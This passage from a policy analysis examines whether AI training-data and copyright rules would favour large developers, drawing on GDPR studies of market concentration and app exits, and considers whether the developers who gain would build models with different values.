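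Licence fees could also protect large developers, as the Justice Department feared. A developer that pays may get paywalled archives and live feeds that a rival cannot easily scrape. The department notes that publishers sell these whether or not training is fair use. Companies with their own platforms have a further advantage, because Google's videos and Meta's posts would become more valuable to their owners if data rights made other people's text harder to use.

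### The example of Europe's privacy law

The nearest precedent is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and raised the cost of handling personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share, although the law applied to them too.

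The overall fall in suppliers and rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google gained market share. Even websites that the GDPR did not legally bind reduced their connections to outside suppliers. This is some evidence that European data rules can spread abroad, at least where they are easy to follow.

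The effect on small companies may have been more serious. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of them means losing much less than a third of the use. But fewer new apps also means fewer chances of an unexpected success.

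These studies support the Justice Department's fear that data rules favour large companies over small ones. They offer much less support for the fear that compliant companies lose to those that ignore the rules, because Google and Facebook gained while remaining within reach of European regulators. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a website can drop an advertising supplier in an afternoon, while a developer needs to plan its training data months before releasing a model. None of the studies covers a market like AI, in which a powerful foreign rival might avoid the law altogether.

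### Whether the winners would hold different values

Lehane contrasted "democratic AI" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" and assumed that the developers who gained from strict copyright would be Chinese. The competition effect similarly depends on the assumption that the winners' models have different values from the losers'.

Suppose compliant developers' market share falls from 80% to 24.7%, as in the case above with a ten-point penalty. If their models score 60 on some measure and their rivals' models score 40, the average across users falls from 56 to 44.9. If the rivals' models score 58, the same fall in share lowers the average only from 59.6 to 58.5.

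Both cases could be realistic if users moved from American to Chinese models, since the models differ far more on Chinese politics than on everyday advice. How much users noticed would depend on how often they asked about Chinese politics.

Permissive data law is a poor guide to who these winners would be. Japan and Singapore both have more permissive data laws than the EU, and neither requires developers to uphold socialist values. A developer that moved its training to Tokyo or Singapore to avoid opt-outs could keep the same staff and post-training and most of the same English text, so there would be little reason to expect its model to become more authoritarian.

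Neither country has produced any of the leading models in Raschka's comparison, despite years of permissive rules. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built versions of its models for Southeast Asian languages on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Its choice of base model may affect the values its users encounter more than Singapore's copyright exception does.

Data rules could also move users from one American developer to another. If the rules favoured the largest companies, as the GDPR did for a time, people would have fewer models to choose from, though the average score might not change. Ten developers with scores from 30 to 70 can have the same average as two that both score 50, but a user who disagreed with both remaining developers would have no alternative.
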